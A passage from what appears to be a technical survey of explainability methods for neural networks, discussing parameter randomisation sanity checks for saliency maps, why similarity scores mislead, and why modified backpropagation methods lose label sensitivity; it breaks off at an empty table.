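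Two models can have the same accuracy, and even the same output for every example in a dataset, while using different features. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, and one model computes $x_1$ while the other computes $x_2$. Their outputs will match on any test set drawn from this data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each gradient is correct for its model, since changing $x_1$ alone changes only the first model's output.

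This can happen with medical images. Arun and colleagues note that a chest tube in an X-ray implies a collapsed lung, because doctors use such tubes to treat it. One network might detect the tube and another the edge of the lung, with equal accuracy on patients who have both. An auditor needs the two maps to differ, because the network that relies on the tube could miss patients who haven't been treated yet. A method with high repeatability might hide this difference.

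Arun and colleagues acknowledge that maps don't have to agree across models, but consider some agreement desirable. Woerl and colleagues are more careful, noting that SHAP's low signal-to-noise ratio doesn't make it a bad method, because a map that closely follows what each network uses should vary when the networks do. They see the variation as a problem for people who treat one network's map as a fact about the world.

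To find out whether a difference between two maps is a fault, a tester has to compare how the models respond to changes in the input. In the X-ray example, the tester masks the tube and then the edge of the lung, and records the change in each network's output. If both networks respond in the same way, the attribution method has introduced the difference between the maps. If only one network responds to the masking of the tube, the maps should differ at the tube.

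## Reading the result of a parameter randomisation test

Both a pass and a fail in a parameter randomisation test can be misleading. An attribution method fails if its map stays much the same after randomisation, but the two maps can look alike because of how the tester processed them, because the picture contains only one thing to highlight, or because the randomised network still responds to the same pixels. A noisy method can get an excellent score because its maps change, even if they contain little useful information about the model.

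### Signs and shared zeros

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights produce attribution maps similar to those of trained networks. Their workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, preceded their main study. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in defence of integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. They traced the MNIST result to the choices to take absolute values and to include pixels that score zero because of the baseline.

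With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Zero is the lowest possible score in an absolute map, so these pixels share the bottom ranks in both maps, whatever the networks have learned. If a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated, the expected rank correlation is:

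$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1 - p)^2}$$

This gives a rank correlation of 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. In a signed map with about as many positive as negative scores, the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking, where they add almost nothing to the correlation.

Sundararajan and Taly averaged the correlations over 50 images. The signed correlation fell to zero as they randomised the network. When they took absolute values but left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply at the output layer and then levelled off at about 0.4. The remaining similarity comes from multiplying by the input. Two maps made by multiplying the same image by different random numbers had an average correlation of 0.424. A tester who saw 0.4 might report a partial failure, although unrelated gradients would give about the same correlation.

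They also point out that scaling each heatmap to its own minimum and maximum hides changes in the size of the scores. The total of the scores, which completeness ties to the network's output, approached zero during the cascade. This is weak evidence that the map reflects learning, because the random weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01, and weights that small can shrink a network's output whatever it had learned.

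In their reply, Sundararajan and Taly cover one method on one dataset, and they defend signed maps rather than the absolute-value heatmaps many people look at. They don't claim that integrated gradients is trustworthy, and they call for more work on how viewers interpret the difference between a trained network's map and a random network's map.

Scaling can also distort the similarity score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, warn against dividing a map by its largest value, because the result then depends on a single pixel. Doubling that pixel's score alone halves every other scaled score. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the average squared score, which uses every pixel and keeps zero as the point of no contribution. Scaling is necessary for SSIM but not for rank correlation.

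### Tasks and types of data

The digit is the only object in an MNIST image. The trained network's map should highlight it, and a random network's map may well do so too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that similar maps on such a task don't show that a method ignores the model.

They describe the problem in causal terms. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses, so it confounds the comparison between the trained and the random network. Their solution is to consider every task $t$ that the image $x$ could belong to:

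$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\big( A(x, f_t) - A(x, f') \big)$$

Here $f_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $f'$ is a random one. Differences of opposite sign could cancel in this sum, so it is safer to look at each task separately, as their experiments do.

The first experiment used MNIST digits, a random selection of which had the bottom half deleted, and a network trained to recognise which images were incomplete. On intact digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one. In the second experiment, each image had a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added to it. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, if any, both with 99% accuracy. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

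The third experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon. One photograph in each pair came from five classes that determined the label, and the other came from five classes that didn't affect it. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy after fine-tuning. In the published example, its guided backpropagation map highlights only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for the network before fine-tuning highlight both photographs.

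Guided backpropagation therefore responds to some of what a network learns. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and reported no similarity scores. They also compared whole networks, whose lower layers could differ, so their results don't contradict the finding that the map stays the same when only the last layer changes. A harder test would use a single network with outputs for both digits and shapes, as suggested earlier for objects and scenes, so that both tasks share the same lower layers.

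The result also depends on the type of data. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested integrated gradients on the image classifier Inception and on BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to recognise positive and negative sentiment. They ran the cascade with and without the method's usual multiplication by $x - x'$. On an image, the SSIM was only about half as high without the multiplication. On text, the median cosine similarity was close to zero either way.

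They explain that BERT represents each token by many numbers with no visible pattern. A token's attribution is the sum of the scores for these numbers, and the positive and negative scores largely cancel, so the attribution keeps little of the input's structure.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images, but they based this on SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The rank correlations they computed for the image maps fell to about zero after the first step, with or without the multiplier, much like the median for text. The contrast between text and images may therefore come partly from the choice of score. Their advice to compare maps with and without the multiplier is useful either way.

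### Why noise gets a good score

The SSIM formula given earlier multiplies a comparison of two patches' means by a comparison of their patterns. The comparison of patterns is the part that noise affects:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{uv} + C_2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2 + C_2}$$

The first theorem from Binder and colleagues concerns patches with given means and a covariance that isn't negative. The expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

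$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2 + C_2}$$

Independent random numbers have zero covariance, so a method that returns them gets the best possible score. Suppose that both patches have a mean of 0.5 and that $C_2$ is 0.0009, a common value for maps scaled from 0 to 1. The comparison of means is then 1, and the comparison of patterns gives these scores:

| Maps before and after randomisation | Covariance | Variance of each map | SSIM |
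|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Partly alike | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Partly alike, with separate noise added to each | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Random numbers | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Adding noise halves the score of the partly similar maps, although it tells the user nothing more about the model.

Other scores have the same weakness. Unrelated maps have a rank correlation of about zero, which counts as a perfect result. Binder and colleagues also considered the average squared difference between scaled maps, for which higher is better. Unrelated maps with a mean of zero score 2, and the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2 in their experiments.

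In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary so irregularly that they resemble noise, an effect called gradient shattering. This gives gradient-based methods an advantage in the test. The advantage isn't necessarily unfair, because the irregular pattern comes from the network's weights, so a map with that pattern does depend on them. But the similarity score doesn't measure how much of that dependence is useful to a reader.

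Removing noise can make maps from different networks more similar. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to withstand small adversarial changes. As the number of SmoothGrad samples increased, the ordinary network's maps became more like the robust network's gradient maps, with SSIM rising by up to about 40% on average. Guided backpropagation also brought the ordinary network's maps closer to the robust network's gradient maps, raising the average SSIM from 0.239 to 0.377.

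Bansal and colleagues warn that smoothing can make two different models look misleadingly alike. Alternatively, the noise may have obscured something the networks have in common, since both classified all the test images correctly. SSIM alone can't show which explanation is right.

### When the network is only partly random

A cascade that starts at the output leaves the lower layers trained until its last steps. Binder and colleagues write such a network as

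$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$$

where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $\theta_R$ stands for the random weights in the upper part $g$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a feature, the whole network can't respond to it either, whatever the weights in $g$. A correct map therefore gives that feature no importance before or after randomisation.

For example, suppose the lower part computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and does not use a third feature, $x_3$. At (2, 1, 5), both units are active, so with upper weights of (2, 1), gradient times input gives (6, 1, 0). If randomisation changes the upper weights to (1, −2), the map becomes (−2, −2, 0). The third score is correctly zero both times, because the output does not depend on $x_3$. On a photograph, thousands of such pixels could raise the similarity score between the two maps.

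Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16 by randomising everything above layer 12 with five different seeds and computing LRP maps for three photographs. The outline of a fish, a person's facial features, and a golf ball and flagstick stayed prominent, while a lake's surface and the grass stayed unimportant. A map of the activations at layer 12 already had a similar pattern. The argument is exact only for features the lower layers ignore completely, because random weights above them could strengthen a weak response. But it shows why a faithful method can't always bring the similarity down to zero.

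Their second theorem concerns features to which the lower layers respond strongly. Take a group of large activations and a group of small ones, where every large activation is at least $K$ times any small one. A neuron in the next layer adds them up using random weights drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the small group's total is at least as high is no more than

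$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{small}}}{n_{\text{large}}}}$$

where the two $n$s are the numbers of activations in each group. The theorem gives this as the exact probability, but the proof only establishes an upper limit.

With 10 large activations, 40 small ones and $K = 5$, the limit is about 12%, compared with 25% for two groups with the same number of equal activations. Large activations are therefore likely to dominate the neuron's output even when its weights are random. Methods such as gradient times input, SHAP and some versions of LRP give larger scores to larger contributions of the same sign, so the same regions tend to stand out in the map.

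The theorem covers only a single neuron. Binder and colleagues put activation sizes from ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 into the formula and found low probabilities in practice, but they rely on experiments to extend the result from one neuron to a full map. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the large group's contribution stays positive, because random weights are as likely to be negative as positive. This is another reason an absolute map can stay similar while the signed map changes.

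Skip connections also preserve part of a network's computation under randomisation. In a ResNet, each block adds its result to a copy of its input, so information can pass around the block's weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer in the last block of a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals, and the LRP map barely changed. They separated the attribution by route and found that randomisation strongly altered the part passing through the weights, while the larger part, passing through the skip connection, stayed almost the same.

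They approximate this network as the sum of a part that depends on the random weights and a part that doesn't:

$$\hat{f}(x, \theta_R) = a(x, \theta_R) + b(x)$$

A linear attribution method's map is the sum of the maps for $a$ and $b$, so randomising $a$ leaves the map for $b$ unchanged. Suppose $b$ contributes (5, 1) and randomisation changes $a$'s contribution from (0.5, −0.5) to (−0.4, 0.6). The full map then changes only from (5.5, 0.5) to (4.6, 1.6), and a method that changed it more would misrepresent the network. This argument applies to randomising one layer at a time. In a cascade, the layers above the block are random too, so the information from the skip connection also passes through random weights.

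Some layers may be redundant, so randomising them may change nothing that matters. The ResNet result supports this. If the network behaves almost as before, a similar map is evidence for the method rather than against it. But a similar output for one image doesn't show that the behaviour is the same, because the network could reach that output using different pixels. A tester can check this by masking a few regions of the image and comparing the effect on the output before and after randomisation.

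### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two changes to the model parameter randomisation test, or MPRT. The first, Smooth MPRT, adds noise to the input $N$ times and averages the maps before comparing them:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\left( \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A(x + \eta_i, c, f),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A(x + \eta_i, c, f') \right)$$

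Here $\rho$ is a similarity score, $\eta_i$ is random noise and $f'$ is the randomised network. They recommend $N = 50$ because results changed little beyond 50 samples. They also randomised the layers from the input upwards, which removes the strong activations in the lower layers first.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, smoothing clearly raised the SSIM of the gradient-based methods, while guided backpropagation and a version of LRP hardly changed. The first theorem would predict this if noise had been keeping the gradient scores low. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains only a small part of the gap, or averaging 50 maps leaves much of the noise in place.

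Smooth MPRT also changes what the tester evaluates. Averaging gradients over noisy inputs is SmoothGrad, so a test of the gradient becomes a test of SmoothGrad. The result doesn't help someone who plans to use the original, noisy gradient maps.

The second test, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures the complexity of each map and asks how much this rises when the whole network becomes random. A program sorts the scores into bins and computes the entropy from the share $p_i$ in each bin:

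$$\xi(A) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(A') - \xi(A)}{\xi(A)}$$

where $A$ is the original map and $A'$ the new one. Suppose that 75% of the original scores fall in one bin and 25% in another, giving an entropy of 0.56. If the new scores spread evenly over four bins, the entropy is 1.39, and the result is a rise of about 147%. A method that always returns the same kind of random numbers would have a rise of about zero, so noise no longer gets the best score.

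A histogram of attribution scores doesn't record where the scores are in the image. If the highlighted area moved from a dog to a cat but the scores kept the same values, the entropy would stay the same and the test wouldn't detect the change. A positive result shows that the distribution of scores became more complex, but the map may still depend on the weights when the result is zero.

Hedström and colleagues applied Efficient MPRT to ten attribution methods and random attributions, using ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was best in every case. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original conclusion. Random attributions ranked lower than in the original test, but LRP with the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked below them by small margins.

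They also measured the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give similar scores and rankings after slight changes to the inputs or weights, and different ones after disruptive changes. Efficient MPRT came first in nine of the 16 combinations of data, network and attribution methods, and Smooth MPRT came first in the other seven. The original test still beat each revised test in four combinations, and many differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The highest reliability was only 0.74. These results support using the revised tests as additional checks, but not relying on either one alone.

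Starting at the input also has a drawback, because the test could easily miss a method's insensitivity to the last layer. Once the first layer is random, every later layer receives unfamiliar signals, and the map may change for that reason alone. A cascade from the output reveals insensitivity to the last layer at its first step.

### Controls for the test

To measure how far the network's output has changed, a tester should compare all the logits, because the predicted class can change after a tiny shift or stay the same after a large one. If the logits and the effects of masking are almost unchanged, that randomisation step can't show whether the method is sensitive to the model. Binder and colleagues also suggest comparing only the features to which the unrandomised layers respond, and leaving out the part of the map that comes through skip connections. Both depend on the architecture,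 so they are harder to apply to every model.

A tester should normally report signed and absolute rank correlations, a Pearson correlation and, for images, SSIM, because different similarity scores can emphasise different parts of a map. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports absolute rank and Pearson correlations for an image model called HiT. At the classification layer, the rank correlation fell more steeply than the Pearson correlation. Every pixel's rank counts in the rank correlation, while a few very large attribution values can dominate the Pearson correlation. If many pixels are zero in both maps by design, the tester should also compute the rank correlation without them.

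A low or high score still needs a reference point. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) provide one in *GNN-VIEW* by comparing random networks with each other. They tested integrated gradients and gradient times input on a weather model that passes information through a graph covering the Earth. They randomised all its weights at once with five different seeds, then compared each random model's map with the trained model's map and with the other random models' maps.

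The random networks share an architecture and an input but no learned weights. The similarity between their maps therefore shows how much the input, architecture and attribution method can produce without training. It also includes the effect of the model's skip connection, which copies the predicted variable's value from six hours earlier directly to the output. These invented correlations show how to read the comparison:

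| Trained against random | Random against random | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | No sign that training changed the map |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | The map depends on the learned weights |
| 0.0 | 0.0 | The map may depend on the weights, or it may be mostly noise |

In forecasts for Hurricane Laura (2020), the correlation between trained and random maps was always lower than the correlation among random maps. The method gave similar results for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors. A method that returned noise could not produce this pattern, because both correlations would be about zero.

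Lucatelli and colleagues used Pearson correlation because they expected the many near-zero scores in their maps to inflate the rank correlation. They also compared the maps with the inputs, which helps to detect a method that copies the input, and found almost no correlation between the spatial patterns. But the ranking of weather variables by total attribution partly resembled their ranking by size, so the researchers used removal tests to check whether integrated gradients had found the variables that affected the forecast.

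Before running any of these comparisons, a tester should measure how much the map varies when the model stays the same. Bansal and colleagues did this on 1,735 ImageNet photographs and found that changing only the random seed could change a LIME map. The seed also affected Meaningful Perturbation, a method that searches for a small blurred area that removes the evidence for a class. If two LIME maps of the same trained network have a correlation of 0.6, and the correlation with a randomised network's map is 0.55, most of the apparent change is variation between runs.

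The method's settings can matter more than the seed. Changing the number of image segments in LIME caused 130 times as much variation in its average insertion score as changing the seed. Bansal and colleagues used occlusion on a picture in which a tennis ball was 84 pixels wide. Patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps, because covering such a small part of the ball hardly changed the output. A randomisation test on a blank map would be meaningless. A tester should choose the settings before the test, keep them fixed for both networks, and repeat the test with a few other reasonable values.

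Repeating a run doesn't reveal every kind of noise. The plain gradient, for example, gives exactly the same map each time, however irregular that map is. To measure the irregularity, a tester has to change the input slightly and check that the model's response stays nearly the same, as in a stability test.

### Detecting dependence without ranking methods

Binder and colleagues accept the test's premise that changing a model's parameters should change its behaviour and therefore its maps. They began their study because guided backpropagation and LRP did poorly on randomisation tests but well on occlusion tests (discussed in a later section). They conclude that a similarity score can be used to detect whether randomisation affects a map, but not to choose between two methods that both pass.

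The examples above support this restriction. A correlation of 0.1 isn't better than one of 0.3 if the difference comes from noise, or if the network's unchanged behaviour justifies some similarity. In the published 2023 version of their paper, Binder and colleagues add that adjusting an attribution method to do well on the test might simply select noisier settings.

Used this way, the test distinguishes between few methods. Hedström and colleagues found that the attributions from every method they evaluated changed to some degree after randomisation, so they regard all the methods as passing. Yona and Greenfeld likewise suggest that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

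A yes-or-no test also needs a rule for what counts as a change. Under a very loose rule, a fall in correlation from 1 to 0.99 would count, even if the method barely used the learned weights. A better rule requires the map to change by more than it varies between repeated runs, and requires the trained network's map to differ from random networks' maps more than those differ from each other. If the random networks' maps have nothing in common, the second requirement can't help, and the tester needs separate evidence that the trained network's map is more than noise. If a map stays the same when the network's response to its input has clearly changed, the method has failed to show that change, even if it does well on other tests.

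## Why some methods fail the label and model tests together

When a method passes relevance backwards through a network, switching the target label and randomising the last layer both change the scores that reach the earlier layers. If those layers turn any set of scores into nearly the same map, the method will fail both tests. Sixt and colleagues show that many modified backpropagation methods have this problem.

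### How repeated mixing loses the label

The simplest case is LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, also called the $z^+$ rule, which passes relevance only to inputs with positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −4 to a neuron, they get 60%, 40% and none of its relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition uses the same rule for layers that follow a ReLU.

These shares form one column of a matrix, with a column for each neuron. Every layer therefore has a matrix $Z_l$ without negative entries, and the map is a product:

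$$A(x, c, f) = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n v_c$$

The vector $v_c$ contains the target label's logit and zeros for the other classes. Changing the target label changes $v_c$, and randomising the last layer changes $Z_n$ and the logit. The matrices $Z_1$ to $Z_{n-1}$ stay the same in both tests.

Suppose that every lower layer has two neurons and one of these matrices:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

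One label starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, (1, 0), and another starts with all of it on the second, (0, 1). The maps for the two labels are then the two columns of the product:

| Layers | Maps with $M$ | Cosine | Maps with $N$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 | (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.6) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) | 0.9968 | (0.2, 0.48) and (−0.48, 0.2) | 0 |
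| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 | (−0.072, 0.368) and (−0.368, −0.072) | 0 |

Three layers of $M$ make the maps almost identical, but with $N$ they stay perpendicular, because $N$ rotates every vector by the same angle and shrinks it by the same factor. Negative relevance can therefore preserve the difference between labels, but it doesn't always. If both 0.4s in $M$ become −0.4, the cosines after one, two and three layers are −0.923, −0.9968 and −0.9999, so the two maps end up with almost the same pattern but opposite signs.

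Preserving the total relevance doesn't prevent this loss. Each column of $M$ adds up to 1, so every map in the table made with $M$ also adds up to 1. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) derives several LRP rules from one optimisation problem. On VGG-16, all these rules conserved the output to within rounding error, counting the share assigned to biases, but the maps depended on the class more for some rules than for others.

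### The theorem and its conditions

The general result from Sixt and colleagues concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ of limited size, none with a column of zeros. The matrices must approach a limit that also has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Their product then converges to a rank-1 matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector $c$:

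$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = c\,\gamma^\top, \qquad (c\,\gamma^\top) v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

Since $\gamma^\top v$ is a single number, changing the starting vector $v$ can change the map's size or sign, but not its pattern. Randomising the last layer sometimes made the logit negative, which reversed every sign in the map.

The proof is based on the angles between columns. When the matrices are non-negative, each column of a longer product is a mixture of the previous product's columns, with no negative weights. Each new column therefore lies between the previous ones, so the largest angle can't grow, and the conditions ensure that it shrinks to zero. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no non-zero entries in the same row, which here means that two neurons pass relevance to entirely different inputs. The identity matrix is an extreme case, since multiplying by it doesn't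 mix the columns at all.

The theorem describes an infinite product, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. To see how quickly the product might converge, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random matrices with the sizes of VGG-16's layers. When half the entries were zero and the rest positive, the product's columns were identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications.

Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each neuron receives input from only part of the image. A 1 by 1 convolution doesn't mix positions, so its columns converge only within each position. Overlapping 3 by 3 filters gradually mix neighbouring positions. ResNet-50's last feature maps are so small that a few such filters can mix relevance across the whole image.

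A map that has converged still depends on the input and on part of the model. The surviving vector $c$ comes mainly from the layers nearest the input, whose matrices contain both learned weights and the image's activations. The map can therefore follow the image closely and do well on an input test while failing the label and model tests.

### Three experiments

Sixt and colleagues used 200 validation images to test VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They first compared the map for each image's correct label with the map for a random label. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

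The parameter randomisation test separated the same two groups. Maps from the converging methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even after the cascade had reached the convolutional layers, while maps from the other methods changed. The same grouping appeared on ResNet-50.

These two results fit the theory but don't measure convergence directly, so Sixt and colleagues introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevance at one layer with two random vectors, passed both back through the network, and measured the cosine between them at each layer below. They used five random vectors per image, for a total of 1,000 paths.

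The cosine rose to at least 0.99 for every modified backpropagation method except DeepLIFT. LRP with the epsilon rule and $\epsilon = 0$ didn't converge either, as expected, because it is equivalent to gradient times input. For the $z^+$ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network.

In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed this cosine separately at each position. A value of 0.99 therefore means the relevance at a position has nearly the same pattern for both starting vectors. The total relevance at that position can still differ, so a high cosine doesn't guarantee that the full maps match.

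LRP still converged when it gave some weight to negative contributions, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = -4$, it converged less on VGG-16, but the maps were noisy. (Sixt and colleagues write these $\beta$ values as 1 and 4 because they subtract the negative part.) PatternAttribution also converged, although the theorem doesn't cover it. The explanation for this relies on measurements of a single set of learned patterns.

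DeepLIFT provides the best evidence for the cause. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative weights turn each into the other, so the two mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing and changed nothing else, the method converged, as the theory predicts.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, a method for transformers, uses a similar product. Each transformer layer has an attention matrix that records how much information each token takes from every other token. Rollout averages each matrix with the identity, which represents the skip connection, and multiplies the results. Rollout has no target label to change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that it estimates how much each image patch contributes to the classifier's input regardless of which class scores highest.

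Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured how close these products come to rank 1. They trained transformers to predict people's ages from metabolic data and computed the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two most different rows. It is zero when all rows are the same. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0000015 with 20, while the models' accuracy hardly changed.

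Skip connections slow this process. Averaging $M$ with the identity gives a matrix with 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere. After three layers, the cosine between the columns of the product is only 0.91, and it takes about ten layers to reach 0.9999. If an attention matrix has a coefficient of $\kappa$, its average with the identity has a coefficient of at most $(1 + \kappa)/2$, a bound that Rola (2026) examines in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*. For $M$, whose coefficient is 0.2, the bound is 0.6. The bound is below 1 whenever $\kappa$ is, so adding layers still drives the product towards rank 1 unless the coefficients approach 1.

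Nearly rank-1 products can still reflect training. When Biccari and colleagues summarised each model's rollout as one score per input variable, the scores were almost uniform for untrained models and much less even for trained ones. A parameter randomisation test of the whole network could therefore detect a change, even though rollout can't vary with the label. Biccari and colleagues don't treat these scores as faithful attributions, because rollout leaves out much of what a transformer computes.

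### Why guided backpropagation needs another explanation

Guided backpropagation also fails both tests, but its backward pass isn't a fixed product of matrices, because which negative signals it discards depends on the starting vector. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the method largely reconstructs the input image.

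Consider a patch of two pixels with the values (2, 0), and four hidden units that are all active. Their filters and last-layer weights are:

| Filter | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | −3 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −3 |

The gradient sums the four filters, each multiplied by its weight, which gives (0, −2) for class A and (0, 2) for class B. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights and gives (4, 0), which is the original patch multiplied by two, for both classes.

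The example uses carefully chosen weights, but averaging over many random filters has a similar effect. The active filters all point partly towards the patch, so their average points in the patch's direction. The positive last-layer weights have about the same average for every class. Nie and colleagues prove that, in a network with one convolutional layer, random Gaussian weights and enough filters, the scaled map is approximately the input image for any label. The ordinary gradient also keeps the negative weights, which cancel the positive ones on average and leave noise.

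Small filters make this reconstruction much easier because each filter reconstructs only a small patch. A convolutional network with 64 filters produced a clearer image than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

The proof doesn't cover trained networks, whose filters let some patterns through and block others. For VGG-16, Nie and colleagues argue that the neurons in the first fully connected layer all produce nearly the same map because their weights have similar histograms. This argument is weak because two neurons can have the same weights in a different order and respond to different features.

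The experiments by Nie and colleagues are more convincing. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation produced maps for two random labels that were much closer to each other than the gradient's maps were, in both a trained and a random VGG-16. They also loaded the trained weights only up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. Once the trained part reached the last block of convolutional layers, the map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. With fewer trained layers, more of the background remained.

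A guided backpropagation map shows part of what the convolutional layers let through, but not how the later layers use it to choose a class. The convolutional layers that remove the background also help to produce the network's decisions, so Nie and colleagues go too far in concluding that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to those decisions.

### What the alignment theory adds

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer one explanation for guided backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition, LRP with the $z^+$ rule and RectGrad. All four drop some terms from the backward pass in a way that increases the inner product between the relevance and the layer's activations. Zheng and colleagues call this a negative filtering rule.

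They prove that such a rule approximately reproduces the input in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters. The weights don't have to be Gaussian, as long as they favour no direction. A second theorem suggests why the effect continues through many layers. It shows that, under certain conditions, relevance that already matches a layer's activations produces a map closer to the input than unrelated relevance does. The theorem requires the neurons' weight vectors to be orthogonal and equally long. In VGG-16, random weights nearly met this requirement. Trained weights met it less well, and their maps matched the input less closely.

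Zheng and colleagues dispute the rank-1 explanation. They say it predicts that the map will survive any change to the top layers, and they tested this by deleting weights instead of randomising them. They kept only 0.25% of the input neurons in the fully connected layers and only the first row and column of each filter in the convolutional layers. The maps lost much of their content.

This result shows that the kind of change matters, but it doesn't refute Sixt and colleagues. Deleting almost all the weights can produce columns of zeros or columns with no non-zero entries in common, and their theorem's conditions exclude both. The alignment theory's clearer advantage is that it also covers guided backpropagation and RectGrad.

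Another experiment challenges Binder and colleagues' explanation that large activations keep the map stable. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of the non-zero ones. The resulting maps differed when the pass started near the input, but not when it started from the higher layers. Large activations in the higher layers are therefore not necessary for a stable map. For the $z^+$ rule, rank-1 convergence predicts the same result, since different starting vectors should end in the same direction.

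It is safer to say that these maps show information that can pass through the active units, because the same rules reproduce the input even in a random network, which has learned nothing about its classes. Zheng and colleagues make the stronger claim that the maps show the input information that the model uses in its decision.

### Making the maps respond to the label

Several researchers noticed the lack of label sensitivity before Sixt and colleagues identified rank-1 convergence as a cause. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that LRP gave almost the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant" for a picture containing both animals. They blamed the ReLUs and pooling layers, which select the same active neurons whatever the label. This can't be the full explanation, because the ordinary gradient passes through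 the same neurons and its maps change with the label.

Their remedy, contrastive LRP, computes a second map for the opposite of the target class, subtracts it from the original map and sets negative values to zero. One version uses all the other classes as the opposite, and the other reverses the signs of the target's last-layer weights. Both versions highlighted the zebra when the target was "zebra" and the elephant when it was "African elephant".

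The three-layer example with $M$ shows how subtraction can make the maps for two labels differ without stopping convergence. The original maps are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), and their difference is (0.008, −0.008). After clipping and rescaling, the contrastive maps put all the relevance on the first pixel for one label and on the second for the other, although the original maps are almost identical. After ten layers, the difference would be about 0.0000001 per pixel, close to the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic.

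Gu and colleagues also replaced a 9 by 9 patch around each map's highest point with average pixel values and measured how far the score for the true class fell. The average drops on the ImageNet validation images were:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
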